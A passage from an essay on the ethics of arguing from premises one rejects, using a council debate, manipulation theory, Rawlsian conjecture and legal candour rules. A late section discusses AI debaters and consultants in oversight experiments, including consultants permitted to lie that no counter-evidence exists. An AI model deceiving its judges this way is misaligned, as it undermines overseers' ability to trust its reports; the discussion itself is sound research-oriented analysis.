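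Leaving the condition unstated is less reasonable when a judge gives a verdict for other people to use. Suppose an AI debater wins Ruth's verdict with a case built on T, and the clerk writes down "work orders win". The record leaves out the condition that T is true, even though Ruth gave her honest verdict and the clerk recorded it correctly. Whately thought that the fallacy depended on deceit or an attempt at it, but nobody here has deceived anyone about the result.

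Suppose that the next town's council gives T a probability of 0.1, as Amir does, so the argument gives the council no support for work orders. Its members read only the result, assume that a careful judge had good reasons, and put Q at 0.8. They have adopted Ruth's confidence in Q without sharing the belief that justified it.

The clerk could have written "work orders win, given that harsher penalties deter shoplifting", and the next town could then have used its own view of deterrence. But this wording is correct only if Ruth's verdict depended on T. She might have voted the same way because of D alone, so someone would first have to apply the dependence test by asking whether her verdict would stay the same if she dropped T.

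Ruth can lose track of the condition too. A year later she may remember only that work orders turned out to be the better policy. If a new study then convinces her that harsher penalties don't deter shoplifters, she may not realise she has a reason to reconsider her vote.

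## Deciding whether to use a premise you believe false

Amir thinks T is false, but arguing from it may be what wins Ruth's vote. Whether he may do so depends partly on what he thinks arguments are for. Some theorists hold that Ruth's agreement to the premise is enough, and others that Amir must believe it himself. Philosophers who write about manipulation consider how he is trying to influence Ruth's thinking, but they disagree about what would make that influence manipulative.

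### Letting the listener's acceptance decide

Hamblin's four tests for a good argument concern what the listener accepts, so a speaker who disbelieves his own premises can pass all of them. *Designing Premises* (2002) lists three standards that theorists apply to premises, which are truth, acceptance and acceptability (roughly, being reasonable to believe). It counts Hamblin as a supporter of the acceptance standard only on one reading of his work. T meets that standard because Ruth believes it. If Amir is right about deterrence, T fails the truth standard, though it could still be acceptable if the evidence Ruth has seen supports it.

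Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed in Amsterdam, also starts from agreement. It treats argument as a discussion aimed at resolving a difference of opinion. The two sides first agree on some starting points, and each may then hold the other to them. A party who denies an agreed starting point, or passes off a disputed claim as agreed, breaks the rules. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser added that speakers choose starting points that suit their audience, which they considered acceptable as long as the speaker keeps to the rules. On this approach, Amir can agree to treat T as a starting point without believing it.

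It is easier to check whether a listener accepts a premise than whether the premise is true. Amir and Ruth disagree about T, so if a good argument needed true premises, they would have to settle their dispute about deterrence before they could agree on whether the argument from T was good. They can find out whether Ruth accepts T by asking her. Amir's disbelief also doesn't affect the logic, because T supports the same conclusions whoever states it. According to *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, such an argument can go wrong if the speaker misstates the listener's commitments, draws a conclusion that doesn't follow or overstates what he has proved. Privately rejecting the premise isn't one of these mistakes.

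One objection is that this standard makes it easier to argue well with gullible people. If Ruth trusted horoscopes, Amir could give her a good argument for work orders from the position of Saturn. A defender could blame Ruth's belief, which she can drop whenever she likes, but she will drop T only if she finds a reason to doubt it, and Amir is withholding one. Also, Hamblin was testing arguments, while Amir wants to know how he may behave. Just as someone can betray a confidence by saying something true, Amir could treat Ruth badly while using a good argument.

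### Requiring the speaker to believe the premise

Goldman's *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation* (2003) gives two rules that apply directly to Amir. Speakers defending an argument should assert its premises only if they justifiably believe them. They should assert its conclusion only if they justifiably believe that it is well supported by premises they justifiably believe. For both rules, Goldman cites his article "Argumentation and Social Epistemology" (1994) and his book *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999).

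His reason is that arguing is part of a larger practice of sharing information. People value true beliefs, for their own sake or as a means to other things they want, so they benefit from a practice that lets them learn from each other. Goldman based his rules on the goal of true belief in the 1999 book and on justified belief in 2003. He thinks the change makes little difference, because a justified belief is more likely to be true. *Potential informant and epistemically responsible* describes the speaker in his model as a potential informant. Amir would be a useful informant for Ruth, since he knows something about shoplifters that she doesn't. If he argues from T, she learns none of it, and she may infer that he agrees with her.

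But Ruth believed T before Amir spoke, so she isn't taking it on his word. Goldman points out that a speaker can be justified in believing a premise when the listener is not, for instance because the listener has reason to distrust the speaker. The reverse can also happen. Suppose Ruth has read a police report that supports T, and Amir knows that the police have since withdrawn it. Ruth is justified in believing T, and so in believing what follows from it, although Amir would break Goldman's rule by asserting T.

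How much this matters depends on whose evidence counts. In *Three Objections to the Epistemic Theory of Argument Rebutted*, Aikin calls a theory "epistemic" if it holds that good arguments lead to knowledge or pursue it. He contrasts Goldman's version, which is social and concerned with truth, with Richard Feldman's, which focuses on the individual's evidence. If only Ruth's evidence matters, the argument from T may be good for her. Goldman could reply that the point of the practice is for Amir to pass on to Ruth news such as the report's withdrawal.

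A second objection starts from Goldman's own goal. If work orders are the better policy, the argument from T gives Ruth a new true belief and no new false one, so on a simple count of true beliefs she is better off. Goldman doesn't discuss this exception, but he defends practices of argument rather than single arguments, which suggests an answer. Speakers who used false premises whenever they felt sure of the conclusion would sometimes be wrong about the conclusion too, and their listeners would have no good reasons to rely on instead.

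Goldman's rules restrict Amir less than they seem to. They apply to factual argument, and Goldman says he isn't dealing with practical argument. So they cover the claim that work orders will deter more theft, but not D or the claim that the council should adopt work orders. The rules also apply only to what a speaker asserts, so Amir could follow them by saying something he fully believes, such as "You think harsher penalties deter. If they do, work orders will deter more than a week in jail."

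A speaker can also rely on a false premise without stating it. For example, an eighty-year-old man might think that people catch flu by getting cold. His nurse wants him to have the vaccine because of his age, but he shrugs when she tells him so. When she then mentions how cold he gets at the bus stop every morning, he books an appointment. She has said nothing false and has good grounds for the conclusion, so she has technically followed both rules. Goldman defends leaving premises unstated when they are widely known and the audience would think of them anyway. That defence doesn't justify using a premise the nurse knows to be false, but his rules for assertion don't forbid it either.

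### Leading the listener away from good belief

Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes. But Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, explains how someone could still manipulate Ruth by giving her a valid argument from her own beliefs.

He starts from the idea that there are ideals for a person's beliefs, desires and emotions. Her beliefs should be true, and when she makes a decision she should attend to all and only the relevant true ones. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the facts and draw her attention to what matters. Manipulating her means trying to move her away from these ideals, and what counts as moving her away depends on what the speaker thinks would be ideal for her.

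Noggle takes several examples from Shakespeare's *Othello*, in which Iago persuades Othello that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful. Iago does this partly by drawing Othello's attention to things that Othello already believes and Iago knows are false. Amir would be doing the same with T, even if he didn't assert it or plant a new falsehood, because he would be trying to get Ruth to decide on the basis of a belief he thinks is false. The nurse is doing this too, if she is counting on the old man's mistake about the cold.

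Noggle has two reasons for judging manipulation by the speaker's view of what is ideal. Doing so keeps manipulation parallel to lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. It also means that a speaker can always tell whether he is manipulating someone, and a rule against manipulation makes sense only if he can. On this view, Amir would not be manipulating Ruth if he sincerely believed T, even if T were false. Noggle accepts that even a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, because the racist thinks the fear is appropriate. The racist is still doing wrong, and Noggle thinks his conduct might even be worse than that of someone who only pretends to be a racist and does manipulate.

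This account explains what is wrong with the argument from T without relying on how the vote turns out. Rational agents aim to have true beliefs and to reason from them, so a person who tries to frustrate that aim in a listener fails to respect her as a rational agent. Noggle thinks this always counts against an action, though not always decisively. In a footnote he considers manipulating someone into a bad state of mind to move her from there to a good one. Whether that is permissible depends, among other things, on how important the good state is, whether she could reach it another way, and how bad the intermediate state is.

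Amir can't use this exception, even though he thinks Ruth would end up supporting the right policy. He hasn't yet tried the argument from D, so he can't say that T is the only way. He also has no plan to move her on from T. The person in Noggle's example eventually gets past the bad state, but Ruth would leave the meeting still believing that harsher penalties deter.

### Choosing reasons only because they work

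In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues, against a common view, that manipulation need not bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. He looks for cases in which a manipulator leaves the listener's reasoning intact.

In one of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate named Jones quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives, although he is very sceptical that it is true. Gorin thinks it plausible that Jones manipulates these voters. He also points out that the plan works only if the voters reason, because they have to see the quotations as a reason to vote for Jones.

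The atheist who quotes the Gospels to a parish wants the parishioners to consider what their own faith requires of them, and they can check this in the text whatever he believes. Jones, by contrast, wants voters to infer, falsely, that he is one of them. The atheist would be doing the same only if he were relying on the parishioners to take him for a Christian.

Another of Gorin's cases comes closer to Amir's. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, shows him the most powerful arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James never said that life without God is worthless, because Jacques already thought so.

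The philosopher Claudia Mills defined manipulation in 1995 as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Gorin replies that James disguised nothing. Her definition would also have to cover a speaker who exploits the listener's existing belief that a bad reason is a good one. The amended definition describes Amir's argument from T exactly.

Gorin thinks even the amended definition leaves something out. Mills said that manipulators judge reasons by whether they work rather than whether they are good. Gorin answers that, if so, a manipulator will use a good reason whenever it works better. He imagines a candidate named Green who cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on that issue. She learns from polling experts which policies are most popular, argues persuasively for them whether or not she supports them, and wins. She then carries out her environmental policies, which most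 of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively even if the popular policies were right and so gave voters good reasons to choose her.

Like Green, Amir sincerely wants a good result and picks his reasons for their effect. But he is open about the result he wants and conceals only his opinion of the reason he gives. Ruth would be voting for work orders and would get them, whereas Green's voters get environmental policies they oppose.

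A speaker can adapt to a listener without doing what is wrong in Gorin's cases. Amir considered the effect on Ruth when he stopped telling her that people on work orders keep their jobs and homes, which hadn't persuaded her. He could reasonably pick, from the reasons he thinks good, the one most likely to convince her. He would be acting like Green if he no longer cared whether the reason was good. He can check by asking himself what he would do if he found a flaw in the argument that Ruth hadn't noticed. If he would carry on, he cares only about the effect.

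Gorin also criticises Noggle for overlooking paternalistic manipulation, in which the speaker wants the listener to do what he thinks she has good reason to do. This is only partly fair, since Noggle's footnote covers manipulation for the listener's own good by means the speaker thinks are bad. Gorin thinks some paternalistic manipulation isn't wrong at all. His example is a doctor who words the options so that a severely depressed patient will make the choice that fits the patient's own considered judgement. He excuses her because the depression has left the patient unable to respond properly to reasons, and because the choice is good from the patient's own point of view. Amir can't use the same excuse. Ruth listened to his reason about jobs and homes, and her not being persuaded doesn't mean she was unable to weigh it.

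### Comparing five cases

Three of the cases to compare are Amir's argument from D, his argument from T, and the nurse's remark about the bus stop, which leads to a true conclusion through a false belief.

Another is a reductio, in which a speaker assumes a claim to show that it leads to something unacceptable. Suppose the council lengthened its jail terms three years ago, and Ruth has said the change made no difference to theft. Amir assumes T, infers that the longer terms should have reduced theft, and asks her which of the two claims she wants to give up.

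The last case involves Neil, another councillor, who thinks the council owes nothing to people born outside the town. Amir finds this view repugnant. But he knows that most of the shoplifters in jail were born in the town, so he could win Neil's vote by telling him that work orders would mainly help local people.

All five arguments meet the acceptance standard if the listener really holds the premise and the conclusion follows from it, but they differ in which of the other standards they meet.

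| Case | Does the speaker assert a factual premise he or she rejects? | Is the speaker leading the listener away from what he or she thinks is good belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Reductio of T | No, Amir only assumes T | No, he is trying to correct a belief he thinks false |
| Argument from D | No, D is a value | It depends on how Amir thinks Ruth should decide |
| Argument from T | Yes, unless he argues only from "if T" | Yes |
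| The nurse and the bus stop | No, she leaves the false premise unstated | Yes, if she is counting on the mistake |
| Neil and the local shoplifters | No, what Amir tells him is true | Yes |

The reductio is the easy case, because it doesn't need a true premise and leaves Ruth less attached to a false one.

The argument from D is harder to classify. If Amir thinks that nobody should give desert any weight, then on Noggle's account he manipulates Ruth by drawing her attention to it, because he is trying to get her to decide on the basis of something he thinks irrelevant. But if he thinks that a councillor should vote by the values she has thought through when reasonable people disagree about values, he is helping her do what he thinks she should, and Noggle would call it counsel. Amir would use the same words and have the same low opinion of desert in both cases, and would differ only in what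 he thinks a good decision by Ruth would be.

He can't say the same about Neil. Amir doesn't think a councillor should vote by a considered view that outsiders count for nothing. If he appeals to that view to win the vote, he is close to Noggle's pretend racist. He could still use it for internal critique, by pointing out that Neil's own vote for jail mostly burdens the people Neil says he cares about. This remains internal critique as long as Amir only shows the conflict in Neil's position and doesn't go on to recommend work orders because they help the people who count.

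### What separates them

When Amir argues from T, he holds back evidence that might change Ruth's mind, but he has no such evidence about D. This difference between facts and values doesn't always hold, because a value can rest on a factual belief. If Ruth cared about desert only because she thought victims recover faster when offenders suffer, Amir's evidence on that point would matter as much as his evidence on T.

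It also matters whether the speaker has other reasons to believe the conclusion. Suppose a salesman for the company that would run the work scheme privately thinks it no better than jail. He and Amir could give Ruth the argument from T in the same words. If Amir persuades her, she at least reaches a conclusion that someone who has thought about the question believes. She lacks that protection if the salesman persuades her, because he doesn't believe the conclusion himself. But Amir's other reasons don't support T, and Ruth can't rely on them if she doesn't accept them.

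A false premise can do harm after it has persuaded someone. If the old man's daughter starts driving him into town next year, he will no longer wait in the cold and may decide that he doesn't need the vaccine, although his age will put him at more risk than before. Ruth will have voted publicly on the ground that harsher penalties deter. If someone later proposes doubling every fine in the town, she will have a reason to agree that Amir helped to supply. After the reductio, by contrast, she would be less likely to rely on T again.

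A related test is whether the listener would keep the premise after considering the speaker's information. Ruth would probably keep D, since she has heard Amir's objections and has lived with the idea for years. She might well give up T. Amir has to guess at this, and he could be the one who is wrong about deterrence. Showing Ruth his evidence would help them both if she found a flaw in it.

Finally, a false premise may harm people other than the person who accepts it. The old man mostly risks his own health. Ruth can accept a risk only for herself, but her vote decides what happens to shoplifters and shopkeepers who never agreed to T. If Neil hears from Amir that birthplace is a fair basis for policy, later votes will harm people born elsewhere.

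### Questions for the speaker, in order

These differences suggest an order for the questions a speaker can ask when deciding whether to use the premise. Questions whose answers may make the others unnecessary come first.

1. Is the speaker asking the listener to rely on the premise, or only showing where it leads? If he is only showing where it leads, he may go ahead.
2. Does he have reasons of his own for the conclusion? If not, he should stop, because he would be urging her to accept something he sees no good reason to accept.
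3. Is the premise a value he finds repugnant? If so, he may criticise her position with it but should not ask her to act on it.
4. Would she keep the premise if she knew what he knows? For a claim of fact, he should show her his evidence before he argues from it. For a value, he should ask her about cases in which it would cost her something. If she drops the premise, he needs another argument.
5. Will she rely on the premise more in future because of his argument? If so, he should look for one that does without it.
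6. Who pays if the premise is wrong? If other people do, he should make sure that he could defend the decision to them without it.

Amir's argument from D passes every question. He is asking Ruth to rely on D, but he has his own reasons for supporting work orders and doesn't find D repugnant. Ruth would still hold D after thinking it over, and she already relies on it whenever she thinks about punishment. Amir could also defend work orders to a shoplifter by talking about jobs and homes. His argument from T doesn't pass the fourth question until he has shown Ruth his evidence. The nurse should also stop at the fourth question and explain that a virus causes flu. The argument to Neil fails the third question.

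Only the speaker can answer most of these questions with any confidence. Noggle similarly argues that to know whether one person is manipulating another, an outsider would have to find out what the first person thinks is ideal for the second, what he thinks her current state of mind is, and how he expects to change it. Noggle therefore prefers norms that make people feel guilty about their own manipulation to a system of blame and punishment.

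### Where the standards still disagree

Suppose Amir follows the fourth question and gives Ruth his evidence on deterrence, and she reads it carefully but still believes T. Under the acceptance standard, he may use T freely, as he could before. Under Goldman's rules, he may argue from "if T" but still may not assert T, because her careful reading gives him no reason to believe it.

The answer is less certain on Noggle's account. Amir tried to correct Ruth's belief and failed, so he isn't exploiting her ignorance. But he would still be steering her towards a belief he thinks false just as she decides, much as Iago did. Ruth's awareness of this wouldn't automatically clear him, since Noggle allows that people can fall for manipulation they know about. Amir could say that she was going to vote on the basis of T anyway, and that he only showed her which vote T supported. If so, he hasn't moved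 her further from the ideal, though he has if she was about to decide on some better ground.

The standards also differ on some speakers who believe their premises. Suppose Amir believes T on good evidence and gives Ruth a sound argument from it, but would have told her the opposite if that had been more persuasive. Ruth accepts the premise too, and he isn't trying to lead her away from anything he thinks true. Only Gorin's cases count against him, because he gives a good reason without caring that it is good. Ruth loses nothing by accepting this argument, but she would be making a mistake if she trusted his next one because this one was sound.

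## Telling the listener that you do not share the premise

If Amir argues from a premise he rejects, he can say so. He might tell Ruth that he doesn't think harsher penalties deter shoplifters, and then show her what follows if they do. She could no longer mistake T for his own view, and he would not be breaking Goldman's rule against asserting what one doesn't believe. Disclosure means telling the listener that one does not assert the premise one is arguing from. John Rawls required it of citizens who argue from each other's religions. Lawyers rarely say this in court, because everyone there already knows they speak for a client.

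### Rawls on reasoning from conjecture

People in a free society hold religious, philosophical and moral outlooks that conflict. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, calls these comprehensive doctrines. When officials and candidates argue about the constitution or basic justice, he wants them to offer reasons that other citizens could reasonably accept whatever their doctrine. For Rawls, a public justification starts from premises that the speaker accepts and thinks others could reasonably accept too.

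Rawls adds two forms of discourse that he does not count as public reasoning. In declaration, people state their own doctrine and show how it leads them to support fair political principles. In conjecture, they reason from what they believe or guess to be someone else's doctrine, and try to show him that he can support those principles too, despite what he may think. For example, suppose a secular citizen meets a believer who fears that tolerating other religions betrays his own. She could suggest that God sets limits to people's liberty, and that toleration is one of them. She offers this as something the believer could say consistently with his faith, without asserting it herself.

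According to Rawls, conjecture must be sincere and not manipulative. Speakers must explain their intentions and "state that we do not assert the premises from which we argue". They should aim to clear up a misunderstanding, which he says may be their own as much as the listener's.

Amir could technically follow Rawls's rule by saying that he takes no position on deterrence, but Ruth would not find out that he has evidence against T. That omission matters less for the doctrines Rawls had in mind. If an atheist tells a Christian that he doesn't share her faith, she has probably heard his reasons before, but Ruth may never have heard Amir's evidence about shoplifters.

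Conjecture also has a limited purpose in Rawls's theory, which is to help a listener accept political principles that the speaker supports on other grounds and could defend to anyone. Amir meets this condition because he can defend work orders by talking about jobs and homes. The salesman who privately thinks the work scheme is no better than jail does not meet it, and telling Ruth that he rejects T would not change that.

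### Three objections and Schwartzman's replies

Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, develops Rawls's brief remarks into a way of arguing with citizens whose religion seems to conflict with public reasons. He answers objections about insincerity, cultural imperialism and the speaker's standing to be believed about someone else's doctrine (epistemic authority).

Schwartzman's reply to the worry about insincerity depends on disclosure. A speaker who argues from a faith he doesn't hold isn't pretending to take it seriously if he says what he believes and why he is arguing this way. *Micah J. Schwartzman*, a profile of his work, describes his view that officials who justify their decisions insincerely disrespect the people they govern and corrupt public deliberation.

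A sincere speaker may still be biased, a problem Schwartzman also discusses. If Amir badly wants work orders, he may unknowingly read Ruth's idea of desert in whatever way supports them. Disclosure gives her a reason to check his reading, but she still has to check it herself.

In *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, Clayton and Stevens (2019) criticise conjecture, but they reject the charge that it is cultural imperialism, in which outsiders impose foreign values on a tradition by telling believers what it implies. They point out that the speaker doesn't challenge the tradition's basic claims and accepts them for the sake of argument. Drawing on Schwartzman, they add that an outsider is sometimes the better person to speak, because a believer who made the same argument might be ostracised or branded a heretic, or might have no authority within the community.

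Listeners may also doubt that an outsider understands the doctrine well enough to interpret it. Schwartzman suggests that the speaker state his credentials, which would normally mean years of study. Some believers will answer that nobody can understand their faith without having lived it or read its scripture in the original language. Schwartzman thinks this standard is unreasonably high. A faith that outsiders cannot learn to understand is hardly a suitable basis for using public power over them.

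That reply works against a believer who wants the law to enforce his religion. It works less well as a defence of the speaker, who may have misunderstood the doctrine. Amir has the same problem with D, since he is telling Ruth what offenders deserve by a standard he doesn't use himself, but he can let her correct him. He needs no special standing to talk about T, because anyone can read the evidence on deterrence.

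### Being sincere and seeming sincere

Clayton and Stevens argued in 2014 that politicians face a dilemma when they answer religious opponents of liberal law. In their example, Ian thinks God commands the state to enforce his religion, Donald thinks God commands that faith be free, and Richard doesn't believe in divine commands. A politician alienates Donald if she tells Ian that there are no such commands, and Richard if she tells Ian that he has misunderstood them. She can avoid alienating either by saying "if God commands these things, then you should accept this law", but Ian may think her disingenuous, because she obviously wants him to accept the law.

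Wong (2018), in *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour*, replies that it is normal to have a view but disingenuous to conceal it. He asks more of the speaker than Rawls did. She must disclose her own beliefs and her reason for arguing, and be open to changing her mind, even about liberalism. Wong's example is US Senator Bernie Sanders's 2015 speech at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders, a secular Jew, quoted the Bible to argue that Christians should find vast inequality intolerable, and told the students that he was no theologian. The speech left most of their conservative views unchanged, but some said they appreciated his sincerity and a few became supporters.

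Clayton and Stevens accept Wong's account of what sincere conjecture requires, but they answer that a speaker can meet both conditions and still seem biased, arrogant, insincere or unqualified. Disclosure may even make this worse. Someone who says that there is good evidence against the listener's belief, but that the belief would support liberal law if it were true, may sound as if he has no respect for it. They suggest leaving conjecture, where possible, to people who share the listener's faith. In their view, Sanders had some advantage even at Liberty, because Judaism is closer to Christianity than atheism or Islam is.

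They call this a practical objection, not a principled one. They also say that which approach persuades more people is an empirical question, and neither side in this exchange offers more than examples. Sanders's audience shows that some listeners respond well to a speaker who is open about being an outsider, but the newspapers quoted only a handful of students, too few to show how many listeners do.

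Their suggestion would suit Amir's argument from D, because he could ask a colleague who believes in desert to make it to Ruth sincerely. For his argument from T, using a colleague would be worse than making the argument himself. A colleague who believes that harsher penalties deter would have no doubts to disclose, so Ruth would never learn that the person who arranged this thinks the premise is false.

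### Whether her own reasons are enough

Some philosophers think Amir's opinion of the premise hardly matters. In *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, Vallier (2010) distinguishes two accounts of what justifies a law to the people it binds. The consensus account requires reasons that those people share, while the convergence account allows each person to have a different reason. On the convergence account, Ruth could accept work orders because of desert and Amir because of jobs and homes, and the law would be justified to both. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends this account, attributes it to Gerald Gaus and Vallier among others, and notes that it is still a minority position.

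For a convergence theorist such as Gaus, Amir only needs to believe that Ruth has good reason, by her own standards, to accept his proposal. He doesn't have to find her reason convincing. This fits D well, because Ruth has thought about desert for years and Amir can honestly say that someone with her values has good reason to prefer work orders.

The convergence view allows an undisclosed argument from D more easily than an undisclosed argument from T. What counts as a good reason for Ruth depends on her standards of evidence as well as her present opinions. If Amir thinks his evidence would change her mind about T by those standards, he can't also think that T gives her good reason to vote for work orders. Gaus asks only what someone would accept after a respectable amount of good reasoning, not what a perfectly informed person would conclude, but reading one colleague's evidence is surely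 within that limit.

In *Motive Matters*, Neblo (2014) objects to ignoring the speaker's own reasons. He thinks most of Rawls's statements require only that the speaker sincerely believe that his reasons don't depend on a comprehensive doctrine, that others would recognise this, and that someone could reasonably give them real weight. The speaker need not find them decisive himself. Neblo points out that reasonable people disagree about almost every national issue, so respectable arguments are available for nearly any position. Someone who opposes affirmative action only because he dislikes black people can therefore use a respectable argument against it. Neblo also cites research by Jacobs and Shapiro on politicians who settled on a policy and then used polls to choose the rationale.

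Neblo proposes a stronger requirement, that speakers believe the public reasons they give are the strongest available and choose the policy those reasons favour. He would also let citizens question each other's motives. His proposal would expose speakers who don't care about their own arguments, but it would also rule out Amir's argument from D, which he openly regards as the wrong way to think about punishment. That seems too strict if Amir has told Ruth so and she can weigh the argument for herself.

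### Lawyers and the judge's premises

A lawyer can argue from premises she rejects without telling the court, because the court knows from her role that she speaks for a client. Under Rule 1.2(b) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most US states base their own rules, representing a client doesn't amount to endorsing the client's views.

Rule 3.4(e) goes further and forbids a lawyer at trial from stating a personal opinion about the justness of a cause, the credibility of a witness or the guilt of an accused. She can't tell the jury whether she believes her client, so on these subjects the rule also prevents the kind of disclosure that Wong wants.

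Rule 3.3, on candour to the tribunal, bars her in that role from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law, or offering evidence she knows to be false. If a binding legal authority directly contradicts her case and her opponent hasn't mentioned it, she must do so. When she appears before a judge without the other side, she must also disclose all the material facts she knows, including those that hurt her client.

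These rules might not stop a lawyer from using T. "Knowingly" requires actual knowledge, and a lawyer with Amir's opinion of deterrence might believe that T is false without knowing it. If she knew of a study that disproved T, she couldn't assert it, but in an ordinary trial she would not usually have to volunteer the study.

A town council is also not a court, so Ruth might not realise that a speaker has a client. Rule 3.9 therefore requires a lawyer who appears for a client before a legislative body to say so. If the company that would run the work scheme sent its lawyer to the meeting, she would have to tell the council that she represented someone. The rule doesn't apply to a salesman who isn't a lawyer.

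### Textualist arguments in Bostock

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether firing someone for being gay or transgender violates that ban. Several justices were textualists, who hold that a law means what its words ordinarily meant when the legislature passed it, regardless of what the legislators expected it to do.

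The employees' lawyers argued on those terms. Pamela Karlan, who represented Gerald Bostock at the hearing, opened with the example of an employer who fires a man for dating men but doesn't fire women who date men. She argued that this employer treats the man worse because of his sex. Justice Neil Gorsuch, a textualist, wrote the opinion for the six justices who sided with the employees.

Karlan's argument alone doesn't show what she thinks of textualism, since she was representing a client. The views of William Eskridge, a law professor, are easier to establish. His book *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation* (1994) argued that the meaning of a statute should develop as circumstances change. He and Andrew Koppelman later filed a brief supporting the employees that relied on the words of Title VII. Eskridge could fully believe his reading of Title VII and still reject the textualist claim that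 the original meaning of the words should settle the case.

The justices could have learned this from his book, and they knew that he was trying to persuade them. They had also published their own views on interpretation, so Eskridge didn't have to guess at those views or exploit a belief they had never examined. A judge's method of interpretation is more like Ruth's view of desert than her view of deterrence, because it concerns how a judge ought to decide. *Bostock* is therefore a good precedent for Amir's argument from D, but it gives much less support to using T.

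Textualism itself faced little challenge in court, even with lawyers arguing both sides. The employers' lawyers also relied on what the words ordinarily meant in 1964, and the dissenting justices accused the majority of misreading the text. Each side thoroughly tested the other's use of the method, but neither had much to gain by telling textualist judges that their method was wrong.

### Whether an AI debater has the same excuse

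The lawyer's silence about her own beliefs is acceptable because the court knows her role, someone argues the other side, and she may not knowingly misstate facts. The table applies these three conditions to other speakers.

| Speaker | Does the listener know that the speaker must argue one side? | Does someone argue the other side? | What limits false statements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer at trial | Yes | Yes | Rule 3.3 and professional discipline |
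| Lawyer appearing without the other side | Yes | No | The same, plus a duty to volunteer unfavourable facts |
| AI debater | Yes, if the organisers tell the judge | Yes | The opponent, any honesty training and any rules the organisers enforce |
| AI consultant | Yes, if the organisers tell the judge | No | Any honesty training and any rules the organisers enforce |
| Amir | No, he has no such role | Only if another councillor does | His conscience and Ruth's questions |

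An AI debater comes closest to meeting the conditions when the organisers assign its side and the judge knows this. She then has no reason to treat the side it argues as a sign of what it believes. She needs this warning because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models could defend positions they didn't endorse without special training in dishonesty. But she can infer from the assignment only that the debater may not believe its conclusion, not that it chose T because she holds it.

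The judge in *Bostock* had a similar gap in his knowledge, but he could read the lawyers' earlier work and had written the opinions they appealed to. Ruth might not even know that a debater has a description of her. The organisers could at least tell her what it contains.

The case of a lone AI consultant is harder to excuse. When a lawyer has no opponent, the Model Rules require her to disclose unfavourable facts herself, but some consultancy experiments let the consultant hide them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which studied human debaters and consultants, advises judges to press a consultant for plenty of evidence because nobody will supply the other side's. It also tells dishonest consultants that if a judge asks for evidence against their answer, they can lie and say there is none. Allowing this is a sensible way to test whether judges can catch liars, but a lawyer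 who lied this way would break Rule 3.3.

Even in a debate, the opponent only partly replaces a duty of candour, because it can expose a false statement only if it knows the truth and has a reason to mention it. A lawyer also risks her licence if a court later finds out she lied, while a debater that has won has nothing more to lose unless someone checks its claims and penalises it in training.

### What Amir could say

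Amir has no known role to rely on, so he has to tell Ruth himself. For T, a full disclosure might be:

> "I don't think harsher penalties deter shoplifters, because most of them never think about the penalty. I can show you my evidence. I want work orders because they let people keep their jobs and homes. But if you still think harsher penalties deter after seeing the evidence, then work orders should deter more, because sixty hours of weekend work is harsher than a week in jail."

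Ruth now knows that he rejects T, why he rejects it and what he wants. She can look at his evidence before she relies on the argument. If she finds the evidence weak, she may still use T, knowing his objection to it.

A partial disclosure would leave some of this out:

> "I won't argue about whether harsher penalties deter. You think they do, and on that view work orders are the better choice."

This meets the definition of disclosure, since Amir says he isn't asserting T. Ruth might still assume that he is unsure or is saving time. His statement would be adequate if he were unsure and had nothing useful to tell her, but he is withholding the evidence she would most want.

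A misleading disclosure uses the language of openness to give her the wrong idea:

> "I'm no expert on deterrence, so I'll take your word for it that harsher penalties work."

Amir may be no expert, but he isn't taking Ruth's word for it. The remark makes a firm disagreement sound like deference, so she may become more confident in T. He would mislead her in a milder way by saying "some people question this, of course" when he is one of them. He can also mislead her by making the full disclosure only after the council has voted, when it can no longer affect her decision.

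For D, he needs to say less:

> "I don't think desert is a good reason to punish anyone, though I know you do. If a thief owes something back, I think work repays it better than a week in a cell. Tell me if I've got your view wrong."

He has told her where he disagrees and invited her to correct him. He has no hidden evidence, but he should explain why he rejects D if she asks.

### What disclosure leaves unsolved

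Full disclosure does not make T true, and it reaches only Ruth, not the shoplifters and shopkeepers who would pay for her mistake.

Disclosure also does not make every premise fit to use. If Amir told Neil that he finds Neil's view of outsiders repugnant and then appealed to that view, he would not be deceiving Neil, but the appeal would be no more acceptable than if he had said nothing.

Ruth may also give Amir too much credit for being candid. After he admits that he rejects T, she might trust him more when he says that sixty hours of work is harsher than a week in jail. He asserts that claim himself, and his honesty about T is not evidence that it is true. If he privately thinks jail is harsher, he is deceiving her about that premise even though he was open about T.

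The disclosure can also get lost after the meeting, just as the condition on a verdict can. If the council publishes its reasons, Amir should ask it to state that the argument assumes T and to include his evidence against T.

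## How tailored arguments affect people

Clayton and Stevens left open the empirical question of which way of addressing an opponent persuades more people. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments on moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy from values that the audience holds and the policy's usual supporters do not. Amir's argument from D is an example, because he uses Ruth's belief in desert to argue for a penalty he supports for other reasons. His argument from T isn't, because T is a factual claim, not a value. We can therefore learn more from these experiments about his argument from D than about his argument from T.

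Most of the researchers use moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals tend to give more weight to care and fairness than conservatives do, and less to the other three.

### Writing an argument for the other side

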